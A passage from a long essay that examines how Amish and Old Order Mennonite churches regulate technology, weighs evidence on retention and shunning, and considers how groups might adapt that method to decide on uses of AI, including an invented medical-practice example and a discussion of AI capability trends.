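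The rules that lasted usually made each use of a technology take some effort and let other people see who was following them. The rules on hired vans and steel-wheeled tractors did both, but a smartphone takes little effort to use and is easy to hide in a drawer.

### Growth and family size

People who think the Amish have handled technology well often point out that the Amish are flourishing. The population doubles about every 20 years, according to the Young Center. Cory Anderson, a demographer, told Penn State that he had studied records of more than 263,000 people, roughly 90 per cent of the Amish population. The records mainly cover 2002 to 2011, according to Amish America's *Study*. Amish women have 6.1 children on average, compared with 1.5 for American women generally, and about 85 per cent of people born Amish stay Amish.

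A rough calculation separates the two causes of growth. It leaves out early deaths and converts, of whom Anderson found only 154 in 70 or 80 years:

growth per generation = (children per woman ÷ 2) × share who stay

6.1 ÷ 2 × 0.85 ≈ 2.6

If a generation lasts about 30 years, a population growing at this rate doubles every 22 years, which is close to what the Young Center reports. If only 60 per cent of children stayed, it would still double in about 34 years. The Amish population would stop growing only if about two-thirds of children left. With 1.5 children per woman, it would shrink by more than a third each generation, even if 85 per cent stayed.

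So we can learn little about technology rules from growth unless the rules also help to produce large families, which they might. Kraybill thought cars led the Horning Mennonites into business, where children are less useful than on a farm. But Anderson says nobody yet has a rigorous statistical explanation of why some groups kept having large families when most Americans stopped.

Families in stricter churches do seem to have more children. In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) used a national survey to study women who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, the usual Amish dialect. At the birth rates they found, a woman who was married throughout her childbearing years would have 8.4 children. The figure was 11.2 for women living on farms without a telephone, who probably belonged to stricter churches, but that sample was small.

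Farm work does not fully explain the difference. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* describes a study of 37,000 households by Matthew Conrad of the University of Connecticut, in which the strict Swartzentruber Amish had the most children among both farming and non-farming families.

### Strictness and the share who stay

The share of children who join the church is better evidence than growth, because it does not depend directly on family size. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* (Hickey, 2011) gives figures for Ohio in 2005, taken from a book by Charles Hurst and David McConnell. The Andy Weaver Amish, who are stricter than the main Old Order group, kept 97 per cent of their children. The Old Order kept 86 per cent and the New Order 60 per cent.

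Colyer, Stein and colleagues, in *Amish Population Pyramids*, found a similar ranking in the 2010 directory for Holmes County. The Andy Weaver and Old Order churches had the age structure of fast-growing populations, while the New Order had that of a roughly stationary one. They connect this with a common finding in the sociology of religion, that strict churches grow faster than accommodating ones.

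A widely reproduced comparison of Amish groups gives some idea of what "strict" means in practice. Seven of its fifteen technologies appear here. "Some" means that only part of the group allows the item.

| Group | Field tractor | Milking machine | Refrigerator | Indoor flush toilet | Air-powered tools | Chainsaw | Motorised washing machine | Allowed outright, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
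| Swartzentruber | No | No | No | No | Some | No | Yes | 1 |
| Nebraska | No | No | No | No | No | Some | Yes | 1 |
| Swiss (Adams County, Indiana) | No | No | No | Some | Some | Some | Some | 0 |
| Buchanan/Medford | No | No | No | No | Some | No | Yes | 2 |
| Andy Weaver | No | No | Some | Yes | No | No | No | 4 |
| Geauga County, main group | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Holmes County, Old Order | No | No | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
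| Elkhart-LaGrange, Indiana | No | Some | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Lancaster | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Nappanee, Indiana | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| Kalona, Iowa | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 |

A stricter group sometimes accepts a technology that a more lenient one refuses. The Andy Weaver Amish have indoor toilets but refuse the motorised washing machines that the much stricter Swartzentrubers accept. The rows are also approximate. Petrovich points out that the Adams County settlement has split into at least five groups that do not take communion together. The comparison leaves out telephones, computers and solar panels, which cause most of the current arguments.

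Retention over time follows strictness less closely. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, used the 1993 directory for the Geauga settlement in Ohio to trace 3,768 adult children. About 30 per cent of those born between 1928 and 1937 were no longer Amish, compared with about 5 per cent of those born between 1958 and 1967. Some of the younger group may have left later, but most people who leave do so as young adults.

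Amish churches were generally accepting more technology during these decades, and Geauga men were moving into factories and construction, where they met more outsiders. Yet more of their children stayed. In the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement, the share of children who left fell from about 18 to 5 per cent over a similar period. By the end, that settlement was losing about as few children as Geauga, although some of its districts allow milking machines, refrigerators and several other things that Geauga's main group refuses.

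Greksa and Korbin suggest that the outside world changed faster than the Amish did, so the two grew further apart even as the Amish modernised. Hickey makes the same argument. If they are right, retention depends on how much a church differs from its surroundings, and a church can relax its rules without losing members as long as everyone else is changing faster.

Rules also cannot explain why most families in a settlement lose none of their children while some lose most of them. Of the 674 Geauga families with grown children, 22 accounted for 37 per cent of those who left. A younger child left in 60 per cent of families where the eldest left, and in 15 per cent where the eldest stayed. Greksa and Korbin suspect that differences in upbringing are the reason, though having a sibling who has settled outside also makes leaving easier to imagine.

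Even if strictness were firmly linked to retention, that would mainly support refusing technology, which a church can do without much deliberation. The Swartzentrubers allow almost nothing in the table, so they have less need for the case-by-case weighing that outsiders admire. Testing the weighing itself would require comparing churches that are equally strict but decide in different ways.

### Churches that accepted the car or the grid

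The 1927 division at Groffdale comes closest to an experiment, because one church split in half over the car. When Kraybill and Hurd wrote in 2006, the horse-and-buggy Wengers were growing by 3.7 per cent a year. But the car-driving Hornings had kept pace with them until the early 1980s, so for about fifty years the car made little difference to growth. Members also chose their own side, so those who chose the buggy may have been more committed from the start.

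One common explanation of Amish retention doesn't fit the Wengers. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that the more traditional Amish lose less than 6 per cent of their children, while the most progressive lose about half. Kraybill's explanation is that progressive families live much like Amish-type groups that allow cars, so leaving is a smaller change for their children. Leaving is a small change for Wengers too. They have grid electricity, and those who leave often join the Hornings, a church that shares meetinghouses with the Wengers and where many Wengers have relatives. Yet the Wengers typically keep 95 per cent or more of their young people.

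Stricter Mennonite groups have not done better. The Stauffers, who farm with horses and refuse electricity, formed in 1845 and, after several splits, had only about 1,800 adult members in 2015. The Wengers already had about 8,000 in 2006. Another strict group, the Reidenbachs, left the Wengers in 1946 over alternatives to military service and later broke up into small family clans. Kraybill and Hurd observe that the smaller horse-driving groups have mostly not flourished as the Wengers have.

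Churches that accepted nearly everything grew more slowly. The Lancaster Conference, the main Mennonite body that Jonas Martin left, had about 6,500 members before the division of 1893 and 11,720 in Lancaster County in 2006. The Wengers grew from about 500 to 8,000 in less time. But the Lancaster Conference also adopted English, Sunday schools, missions and eventually ordinary dress, so nobody can attribute its slower growth to cars.

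The same difficulty arises with the most progressive New Order Amish, who formed a separate fellowship in Holmes County in 1986. They allow grid electricity at home and tractors in the fields, and only about 32 per cent of their children join. At that rate, with roughly five children per family, the fellowship would shrink by a fifth each generation. But in the late 1970s, before the split, about half of the New Order's young people were already not joining. Some leaders wanted to become stricter again, but the faction that left preferred preaching to sanctions, so it had looser discipline as well as looser technology rules.

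### Schooling, language and the price of leaving

Amish children leave school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, which limits the work they can find outside the community. Hickey asks whether more of them would leave the Amish if they had a high-school education, and says nobody can know, because no comparable group of Amish people went to high school. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend high school, and the Geauga group with the lowest losses turned fourteen between 1972 and 1981. The timing suggests that limited schooling may help keep people in, but losses there had been falling since well before then, so schooling can be only part of the explanation.

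A separate language seems to matter less. The Old Order Mennonites of Virginia speak English, even in church, and still drive horses and buggies more than a century after they became a separate group. Farming does not seem essential either. Only about 6 per cent of the Andy Weaver Amish farm, yet they have the highest retention of any Amish affiliation. In Geauga, fathers who worked in factories or construction were no more likely than farmers to have a child leave, but an older study of Lancaster County found that children of non-farmers were 5.7 times more likely to leave.

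Hickey thinks it matters a great deal how much people lose by leaving. He compares the Amish with the Quakers, who once had plain dress, strict discipline and distinctive speech too. Quaker children were members by birth, so they never decided as adults to join, and their meetings could expel them for youthful misconduct. Those expelled lost little, since many kept close ties with their old community. The Amish give young people some freedom first, then ask for a vow and impose a heavy penalty for breaking it. Hickey says the Quakers "had it backward", but he concedes that a vow might not have saved them, because they differed less from their neighbours than the Amish do today.

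The Lancaster Amish could help separate the effect of shunning on growth from the effect of limits on technology. They allow more machines than most Amish but shun strictly, and their affiliation grew from 141 districts in 1991 to 286 in 2010, about as fast as the Amish generally. So limits on farm and household machines may matter less to growth than shunning does. But the Lancaster Amish also have large families, schools that end at eighth grade, a separate dialect and a ban on cars, any of which could account for their growth.

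Strict churches tend to forbid more machines, but they also tend to shun more firmly, live in more secluded places and have more children. There are at most a few dozen affiliations, and scholars disagree about where one ends and another begins. The directories researchers rely on also miss about a tenth of the Amish, including many Swartzentrubers, who would be especially useful for testing the effects of strictness. Researchers can therefore show that strictness and retention often go together, but not how much of the retention comes from the technology rules.

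### Anderson's criticism of Amish studies

Scholars of the Amish may also have made the method look better than it is. Anderson (2017), in *Seventy-Five Years of Amish Studies, 1942 to 2017*, counted 983 scholarly works and traced the citations among them. The most cited 1 per cent received nearly 20 per cent of all citations. Since 1987, more than a fifth of citations have gone to works by Kraybill. When several books agree about why the Amish restrict cars or telephones, they may therefore all be repeating one explanation.

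Anderson also complains that scholars keep asking how the Amish have survived, a question he finds too general to produce much progress. The question also encourages scholars to look for a benefit in whatever the survivors do. Billig and Zook object to Kraybill on similar grounds. The comparison usually omits churches that gave up the buggy, because most counts no longer include them as Amish.

Anderson also criticises a protective attitude, which he traces to John Hostetler, the leading scholar before Kraybill. Hostetler began his career wanting to correct tourist booklets and went on managing the public image of the Amish. Anderson sees the same attitude in Jantzi's warning about social media, because Jantzi, an outsider, was telling the Amish what was good for them. But he also objects to unsupported accusations, and criticises a standard book on the Amish, by Kraybill and two co-authors,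 for discussing sexual abuse over eight paragraphs without citing data.

Anderson has a stake in the argument, because he co-founded the journal that published it and recommends that journal as part of the remedy. His citation counts are still a good reason to be cautious. Scholars who depend on Amish goodwill for their interviews have little incentive to look for families the rules have harmed.

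### What the rules cost

Church divisions are the easiest harm to see. Disputes over telephones, cars, farm machinery, refrigerators and computers have all helped to divide Old Order churches. "One division in a lifetime is enough," said Daniel Burkholder, the deacon who wanted Martin to compromise over the telephone. Some of the hurt lasted much longer than a lifetime. The division of 1893 was mainly about worship, and the Lancaster Conference did not ask the Old Order churches to forgive its part in it until 2004. The Weaverland bishops accepted and asked for forgiveness in turn.

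Lost income is harder to estimate. Members pay for drivers, horses and converted machines, and some lose orders that a connected competitor would get. But their schooling also limits what they earn, and unpaid help from relatives and neighbours saves them money. Greksa and Korbin had the impression that wage labourers in Geauga earned more than farmers, but they had no figures. A proper estimate would have to compare Amish businesses with similar non-Amish ones whose owners had the same education.

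Women and teenagers bear these costs with less say in the rules than the business owners who have won many of the exceptions.

Defenders reply that division lets people live under the rules they prefer. Moving can do the same without a quarrel. In Geauga, between 14 and 20 per cent of the adult children born from 1928 to 1957 had moved to other Amish settlements. Greksa and Korbin had no data on their reasons, but they suggest that some families wanted a different Ordnung, especially a less conservative one. Families with a child who had left the Amish were also about twice as likely to have one who had moved to another settlement. Leaving and moving may both be responses to dissatisfaction, but people who move remain Amish.

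### Shunning and consent

Shunning limits this freedom to choose. A church that shuns strictly may keep shunning a former member who joins a milder church, and disagreement over this practice was one cause of the Lancaster division of 1909 and 1910. Moving to another Amish settlement brings no such penalty, according to Greksa and Korbin, but a member who leaves for a church that allows cars may lose the company of parents and friends. Members are therefore freer to choose among Amish settlements than to leave for such a church.

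The moral objection is that shunning is too severe a penalty for breaking the vow. People make the vow young, after eight years of school, in a community that contains nearly all their relatives and job prospects. It is for life, but people change their minds. Shunning also requires relatives to punish someone they love, whether or not they agree with the decision. In Holmes County in the 1950s, some members left their congregation because they would not take part in a shunning.

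The usual defence of shunning begins with adult baptism. Nobody becomes a member by birth, and those who never join are not formally shunned. Greksa and Korbin say young people understand the consequences of joining reasonably well. Many have tried cars, phones and other worldly things before they decide. Defenders can add that a church that asks for a lifelong promise needs some response when a member breaks it, and that this one lets the person return after confessing.

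This defence is partly convincing, especially against the charge that the Amish trap their children. But a few years with a car and a phone do little to prepare someone for life outside, because they don't provide a high-school diploma or friends who would remain after a break with the church. Greksa and Korbin note that people who never join also receive less contact and support from their families. And the defence barely applies to someone who joined sincerely at 19 and has changed his mind at 40.

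Anderson would say that scholars should not settle such questions for a church they have not joined. That may be good advice for scholars, but it does not address the same complaint from a former member.

Shunning also makes retention harder to interpret. If a person would lose his family by leaving, his staying is weaker evidence that he is content with the rules. It would help to know how many people leave before baptism, when they have less to lose, and how many leave afterwards, but the Geauga directory does not distinguish between the two groups.

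## Proposals to treat AI as the Amish treat technology

Ems thinks people who are not Amish should also decide together how to use smartphones, social media and AI, and she sees value in arrangements that make a device a little inconvenient. But she doubts that the Amish model can be "simply transplanted wholesale onto modern life". She does not recommend shunning to anyone else, and she lists short schooling, limited medicine and strictly enforced gender roles among the model's other drawbacks.

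Several other writers have drawn the same parallel. They tend to say that "we" should decide about AI, but some mean a single person, some a group with its own rules, and some a whole country. An Amish church is a group with its own rules, so its experience is more relevant to proposals for groups than to those for individuals or countries.

### What Zuckerman was afraid of losing

Ethan Zuckerman, who studies the internet at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, discussed the idea in Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024). He had been trying NotebookLM, a Google program that answers questions using documents the user supplies. He gave it his research group's long article estimating the size of YouTube, along with some press coverage. The program produced a good abstract, some questions to ask, and a ten-minute podcast in which two artificial hosts discussed the research and made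 cheesy jokes. It answered a question about how the group had measured YouTube with footnotes to his documents, but when he asked whether snakes are amphibians, it replied that its documents were about social media.

NotebookLM's accuracy unsettled Zuckerman more than ChatGPT's mistakes had. He had told students that they could use ChatGPT for ideas and summaries but could not trust it to be accurate, which gave them no reason to avoid an accurate program. He thought a graduate student who used NotebookLM's summaries for a literature review would get a reasonably high mark. If a scholar's job is to produce as much knowledge as possible, he reasoned, the program may be indispensable. But scholars also teach students to read carefully and connect what they have read, and students who leave this to a program may never learn it. He feared that he might lose the ability himself.

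He considered the Luddites, English textile workers who broke the particular machines that threatened their livelihoods, but preferred the example of the Amish. He asked whether scholars and writers could have "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what AI should do for them and whether the benefits of the changes would outweigh the drawbacks.

The loss he describes would be as great even if the AI made no mistakes, and Amish churches have long worried about such losses. But unlike these churches, scholars and writers have no membership roll, council meeting or common rules. In July 2025 he argued in the same magazine that a world full of AI is not inevitable. According to UMass Amherst (2025), he also called for a global conversation about AI and sustainability, which would be even harder to organize than a meeting of scholars and writers.

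### Restraint by one person

The least demanding proposal is for each person to choose technology more carefully. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes this proposal in *Digital Minimalism* (2019), comparing his approach to the way the Amish take up new technology. A digital minimalist spends time online only on a few activities that strongly support his values, and is happy to miss everything else. Newport thinks ad hoc rules will fail, so people need a full philosophy for deciding which tools to use and how. Neufeld, who draws on Wetmore's research, likewise suggests that people could choose as deliberately as the Amish do, instead of mostly responding to marketing and social pressure as they do now.

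A person can start doing this right away, without anyone's permission. Zuckerman could keep up his own skill by writing his literature reviews without NotebookLM, though that wouldn't preserve his students' skill. The Garbers, the mainstream Mennonites who cut back on casual use of AI, made this kind of choice.

Amish members, however, do not each work out a philosophy alone. The businessman who spoke to Lancaster County parents about phones in 2014 did not believe that people reliably make good choices by themselves. In an article for the Institute for Family Studies, Cody Cook writes that his 12-year-old has found things online that he would rather she did not know about, and he asks how he can enforce rules at home when his neighbours don't. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who recommends no smartphones before high school and no social media before 16. Haidt also wants phone-free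 schools, because parents need to coordinate with one another and with schools to make such rules work. A teenager may lose touch with her friends if she is the only one to give up her phone, but she loses much less if her whole class does it.

One person's restraint with AI, as with other technologies, can protect only what depends on that person. An employee can write her emails without a chatbot, but she will still spend time reading the ones her colleagues used it to write.

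### Rules for a group

Brian Boyd makes the fullest case for group rules in *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, summer 2024). The word "Amistics" comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* (2015), where people of the far future use it for the choices cultures make about which technologies to accept. Boyd argues that a community should first settle what kind of life it wants, then ask which uses of AI would serve that life and which it must give up. He thinks people have always made such choices with their friends, neighbours, congregations and school boards, rather than alone or as one human race.

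He contrasts this with attempts to find values for everyone. In one, funded by OpenAI, the Meaning Alignment Institute had a chatbot interview about 500 people on how ChatGPT should answer hard moral questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot questioned each person until it could state the value behind their answer. Participants then voted on which of two values was wiser in a given situation. Some 89 per cent agreed that the result represented their own value fairly, even if another value had won.

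Boyd admires the experiment but objects that the company would still control which answers people could choose between. The researchers trained a version of ChatGPT to use such values. One researcher, writing as a parent, told it about a boy who hated taking Ritalin and was bored in school. It suggested talking to the doctor and asking the boy what a good day at school would look like. Boyd says he might have told another father to take his son out of the school, and he doubts that OpenAI would let ChatGPT give such advice.

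His alternative is to build several AI systems, each drawing on a single tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism. A chatbot would decline certain moral questions until the user said which tradition the answer should come from. This would make the advice more varied, but an Amish minister could object to an Amish chatbot for much the same reason as to any other. A young man who asked it about his debts would get Amish advice, but nobody in his church would know he was in trouble.

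Boyd's sequence also simplifies the history. The Old Order churches shared some aims before these machines arrived, but they usually ruled on a device after members had begun to use it, and their reasons sometimes changed later. A group that tries to agree on the good life first may never get to decisions about chatbots. It would probably do better to list two or three things it would hate to lose and revise the list as it learns more.

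Boyd himself suspects that a school superintendent answers to too many groups to have a coherent view of what education is for, and therefore of how to use AI in classrooms.

### Small businesses in Pittsburgh

Members of Prototype PGH, a feminist makerspace (a shared workshop and business centre) in Pittsburgh, have tried to work out together what AI is good for. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) describes four workshops held there between January and August 2025 for people with small businesses. The researchers had developed BizChat, a program that uses a language model to help draft business plans. The workshops were about business planning, and the researchers introduced AI as one tool among many so that people could take it up on their own terms, and counted refusing it as a legitimate result.

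Thirty people used BizChat, and nine of them had heard about it by word of mouth. The researchers interviewed ten users. The program helped them put their ideas into the language that funders expect. One jewellery and clothing designer wrote her first business plan with it, reviewed the draft with her business coach, and won a place in a grant-backed fashion week.

But producing a plan instantly raised the concern that people might skip the thinking that planning is meant to prompt. Participants helped one another rewrite generic passages, turn jargon into their own words, and catch statements that sounded plausible but might be wrong. They disagreed about whether a trusted member or an outside expert should introduce such tools.

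This resembles the informal side of Amish practice, in which members watch the first users and discuss what they see. But the Pittsburgh owners then decided for themselves, while an Amish district would eventually have expected everyone to follow the same decision. The study is weak evidence of how well BizChat works, because the researchers were evaluating their own program and the people who agreed to be interviewed may have liked it more than the rest.

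It is better evidence that a group can notice a subtle drawback early. People who were benefiting from the program raised the doubt about skipped thinking within months. The researchers recommend "productive friction" in such tools, much as Ems approves of a telephone that is awkward to carry.

### A whole society's choice

In *Learning from the Amish*, the political philosopher Mathias Risse (2023) argues that mainstream politics in the age of AI should treat technology as about as central as the Amish do, because technology is political and not neutral. Philosophers of technology and political philosophers have mostly worked separately. The main exception is the Marxist tradition, which has long studied technology's role in history, and Risse uses it to distinguish three senses in which technology is political. He thinks liberals in the tradition of John Rawls, who asked what rules people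 would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, also have good reason to accept versions of these three senses.

Risse's conclusion is about what political philosophers should study. It would hold even if the Amish had made poor choices, and it does not specify which tasks a legislature should keep from AI.

Bill Gates has begun to list tasks that should be reserved for people. In an August 2026 essay, he predicted that "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do", as quoted in The National (2026). He calls this domain "Human Reserved". According to GeekWire, he models it on a nature reserve, where people could build roads and houses but choose not to because too much would be lost. One of his examples is telling a patient that a disease is incurable.

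In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates added childcare and jury service to the work he would reserve for people. He would not ban AI completely from education or health care, where a government might protect the profession but let its members use AI. Some protections would be permanent and others temporary, such as those for factory workers too late in their careers to start another. Governments could also phase AI into an occupation over years or decades, and tax AI and robots so that companies have less reason to replace people. Gates estimated that "a very extreme form" of these measures might preserve 40 per cent of jobs at first, "but that's as high as I can get."

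Gates's proposal differs in aim from an Ordnung, since he mainly wants to protect employment, while Amish churches worry more about what a machine does to families and congregations. Flextur, the Amish-run metalworking company in Ohio, uses welding robots, for example. A government would also impose its reserve on people who had made no vow and disagree about what is worth preserving. Axios asks who would decide which jobs qualify and what would stop companies from cheating.

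The Old Order cases suggest that cheating by using AI would be much easier in some jobs than in others. Anyone in a courtroom can see that the jurors are people, but not whether one of them consulted a chatbot the night before. When a doctor breaks bad news, perhaps only she knows whether an AI chose the words.

Gates brought up the Amish two months later, on the podcast Decoder. Amanda Harding, in The Daily Wire, quotes him saying that much of humanity "may choose not to live at the technological frontier", as groups like the Amish do, because of what people get from helping each other. TMZ's *Bill Gates Predicts Some People Will Reject A.I. for Amish Lifestyle* (2026) lists childcare, cooking, art and sports as activities people might keep for themselves even if machines could do them better. Gates was describing a choice people will have, though the headline presents it as a prediction.

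The remark also differs from the proposal in his essay. A law that reserved childcare for people would bind every family, whereas if some families chose human carers, their neighbours could still buy a robot, which is closer to how the Amish live among non-Amish people. According to the abridged Chinese translation in Huxiu's *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026), Gates would go further than either proposal and support slowing AI development worldwide if countries could check each other's compliance, but he has seen no workable plan for it.

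### From church practice to a procedure

A school, company or congregation could adapt the Amish method to decide which tasks to hand to AI, but it would have to follow a more orderly process than the Amish do. The Spectator's *What the Amish can teach us about tech* says that elders often gather to test a new device over a set period, although few of the documented cases followed this procedure.

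The group would first name what it wants to protect, specifically enough that members would notice if it were lost. "Every apprentice learns to price a job without help" would work because someone can check it, whereas "human connection" is too vague.

The group would then divide the AI system into tasks and consider each separately, as the districts Nolt visited did with telephones and the internet. A chatbot is harder to divide, because the same program drafts letters and gives marriage advice. Boyd cites a Harvard Business School working paper that distinguishes "centaurs", who give some tasks to AI and do the rest themselves, from "cyborgs", who work with AI at every step. A group can reserve tasks for people only if its members work like centaurs.

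Next, a few volunteers would try the AI on some of these tasks while observers watched the effects. The observers should include people the volunteers serve or live with, because users may be the last to notice a problem. The group should keep using its old way of working during the trial, so that it can still refuse the AI without much disruption.

After the trial, the group sets limits. It can confine AI to one room, allow it only for some purposes, make people share an account, or require them to go through a colleague to use it. Limits on what AI may be used for have worked poorly on their own, so it makes sense to combine them with something other people can see.

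The group would also set a date for reviewing the rule. Amish churches review their whole Ordnung twice a year but set no deadline for a particular device. A group could let each permission lapse on its review date unless members renew it. People who want to keep the AI would then have to argue for it again, and nobody would have to start a quarrel to raise the subject.

### An invented medical practice

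A medical practice with three doctors, two nurses and a receptionist might agree on two things to protect: someone at the practice should know each regular patient, and the doctors should remain able to diagnose without help. If the staff also assume that an AI will diagnose at least as well as the doctors do, they cannot decide whether to use it by pointing to its mistakes.

One doctor tries the AI for three months while the other two work as before. Scheduling looks like the safest task to hand over. But the receptionist points out that a widower used to ring her every week about nothing in particular, and that she has not heard from him since the AI began taking bookings. After the trial, the staff adopt these rules for six months:

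| Task | What the AI may do | What people keep | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Book and move routine appointments | The receptionist rings anyone who books three times in a month, and regular patients who have gone quiet | She keeps a list of calls |
| Drafting | Draft letters and notes, on computers in the shared office | Whoever signs a letter must be able to explain it | A colleague picks one letter a week and asks |
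| Assessment | Offer a second opinion | The doctor records her own diagnosis first | The program stays locked until she has done so |
| Personal advice | Nothing | Bad news, grief, and whether to continue treatment | A nurse asks patients how these talks went |

The rule for assessment is the expensive one. Suppose that recording a diagnosis first takes two minutes, and that each doctor sees 20 patients a day:

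3 doctors × 20 patients × 2 minutes = 120 minutes a day

In that time the practice could see six more patients for twenty minutes each.

Suppose also that the doctor in the trial saw 1,200 patients and disagreed with the AI about 60 of them. Later tests showed that the AI had been right about 40 and the doctor about 20. The AI was more accurate, but a doctor who accepted all its answers would have been wrong about the 20 patients she had first got right. Ordering a test whenever the two disagree would catch both the doctor's errors and the AI's, but only if the doctor commits to a diagnosis before she sees the AI's answer. So for now the rule helps patients as well as preserving the doctors' skill.

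A better AI might leave only two such patients in 1,200. The two hours a day would then go almost entirely towards keeping up the doctors' skill, and patients would wait longer for appointments as a result. Old Order members bear most of the burden of their own rules, although taxpayers in Mitchell County, Iowa, also paid for the damage from steel wheels. The practice's patients had no say in its rules, so the staff ought to invite some of them to the review and tell them how much longer the rule makes patients wait. A patient who still disagrees can register with another practice without the risk of losing friends that comes with leaving an Old Order church.

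The ban on personal advice requires the practice to give up less, but it also achieves less. It prevents staff from leaving a frightened patient to get advice from a machine. But because it applies only to staff, she can still ask a chatbot about her diagnosis after she leaves.

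## Whether the conditions that make the method work hold for AI

The invented medical practice tried its AI for three months and then adopted rules for another six. That timetable assumes that the AI the staff review in the autumn will be much like the one the doctor tried in the winter. The Amish method depends on this and several other conditions, which anyone who wants to copy it should check:

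1. A group can see what a technology does to other people before it has to choose.
2. The group can split the technology into uses and allow some without the rest.
3. Neighbours can see when somebody breaks a rule.
4. Members share an aim and have bound themselves to it.
5. A group that declines can still earn a living.
6. Other people's use of the technology does not reach those who decline.

None of these held perfectly for telephones or cars, so AI needs to meet them only about as well as those machines did.

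### How long an observation stays true

The Lancaster Amish had lived with party lines for almost ten years when they ruled on the telephone. A party line did much the same things in 1909 as in 1900, so whatever members learned about eavesdropping in the first year was still true in the ninth. The churches had less evidence when they refused cars and the public grid.

People have had four years to watch what ChatGPT does to its users, but chatbots keep changing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Amish churches review their rules every six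 months, and in that time the figure would rise about threefold:

2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

When the medical practice reviewed its rules nine months after the trial began, the newest AI could handle tasks nearly six times as long as those the doctor's first AI could handle. The pace may be increasing. METR studied progress at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A review schedule that suits one year may therefore be too slow for the next.

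However, a threefold rise in task length does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. He found that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier for an AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. But the best models had passed the easier range, about 2 to 30 minutes, by early 2025, so his correction does little to reduce the progress that the threefold rise represents today.

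Naam (2026) makes a more serious criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he compares estimates based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's performance on the companies' own work. For 1 September 2026, the benchmark trend implied that the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and that ordinary work is messier.

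A group deciding about AI would therefore do better to watch its own work than to follow METR's chart. Some of what it sees will also stay true for longer than the chart suggests. The practice's count of misdiagnoses could be useless within a year, because observations about what an AI gets wrong go out of date quickly. Observations about what people stop doing may last longer. The widower, for example, stopped ringing because an AI took the bookings, and a better AI will not make him start again.

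Some harm may occur before anyone can observe it in the first users. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that people and firms stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A student may decide against bookkeeping for this reason before AI has replaced any bookkeepers.

A group can review AI more often. If it met every two months, time horizons would rise by about half between meetings instead of tripling. It could also approve one fixed version of a program and refuse updates, as with Allen Hoover's offline computer. What members learned in the trial would stay true, but their AI would fall further behind each year. On METR's measure, a year-old AI can handle tasks only a tenth as long as the newest one. That would matter a great deal to a software company but hardly at all to a shop that uses AI to write invoices.

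### One program, many uses

Many Old Order limits worked because someone had altered a machine, as with steel-wheeled tractors and black-box phones. Chatbot users type every request into the same box, and they can drift from one use to another without noticing. Suppose a shop owner asks for help with a letter to a customer who owes him money, then asks whether the customer is likely to pay, and then whether he ought to forgive the debt. The first request is clerical, but an Amish man might otherwise have taken the last one to his deacon.

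Using AI within set limits can also have effects outside them. Kulveit and colleagues note that an AI influences what people write even when it only suggests phrases. A rule that allows drafting but forbids advice works only if drafts contain no advice, and a draft reply to an angry customer usually contains some.

The supplier can add new uses too, as OpenAI did when it let people with flip phones call its chatbot.

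Still, a programmer can restrict what software does more easily than a mechanic can refit a tractor. NotebookLM, the Google program that unsettled Ethan Zuckerman, answered only from the documents he gave it. A church or a company could buy a program that fills in invoices and has no box for typing questions. Some developers also publish AI models that run on a computer with no internet connection, so somebody could build a machine like Hoover's with a fixed AI inside it.

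These designs suit clerical work best. A program that people can talk to freely is much harder to confine to approved uses. Someone has to decide where bookkeeping ends and personal advice begins, and the program has to apply that decision correctly in thousands of conversations. A group that can manage with forms and fixed commands can allow some uses of AI and block others about as well as the Amish do with the telephone. If it wants open conversation for some purposes, it will have to rely mostly on its members to keep to those purposes.

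### Who would notice

Discussing rumours that mobile phones had become common in Amish communities, Wetmore writes in *We're becoming a bit more Amish* that "it's hard to follow the rules when you can't be caught breaking them." Chatbot use can be even harder to detect, because a wife or parent may find a hidden phone, but a letter drafted by a chatbot looks like any other letter.

Computers keep much fuller records than the notebook in a telephone shanty, and an employer who supplies the only AI account at work can read every request. But only the person who runs the account sees the log, whereas Amish neighbours could all see one another's power lines and tractor wheels. Employees who dislike this can switch to their own phones, which the log does not cover. They may have good reason to, because a nurse who asks a chatbot about her own illness would not want her manager to read the answer.

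Checking what people can do is often easier than checking which tools they have used. The medical practice checked ability when it had a colleague ask a doctor to explain a letter she had signed. A trade school could have apprentices price a job in a room without computers. They could have used AI the night before, as long as they could still do the work without it. Such checks protect skills well, but they would not show whether a young man had stopped asking his father for advice.

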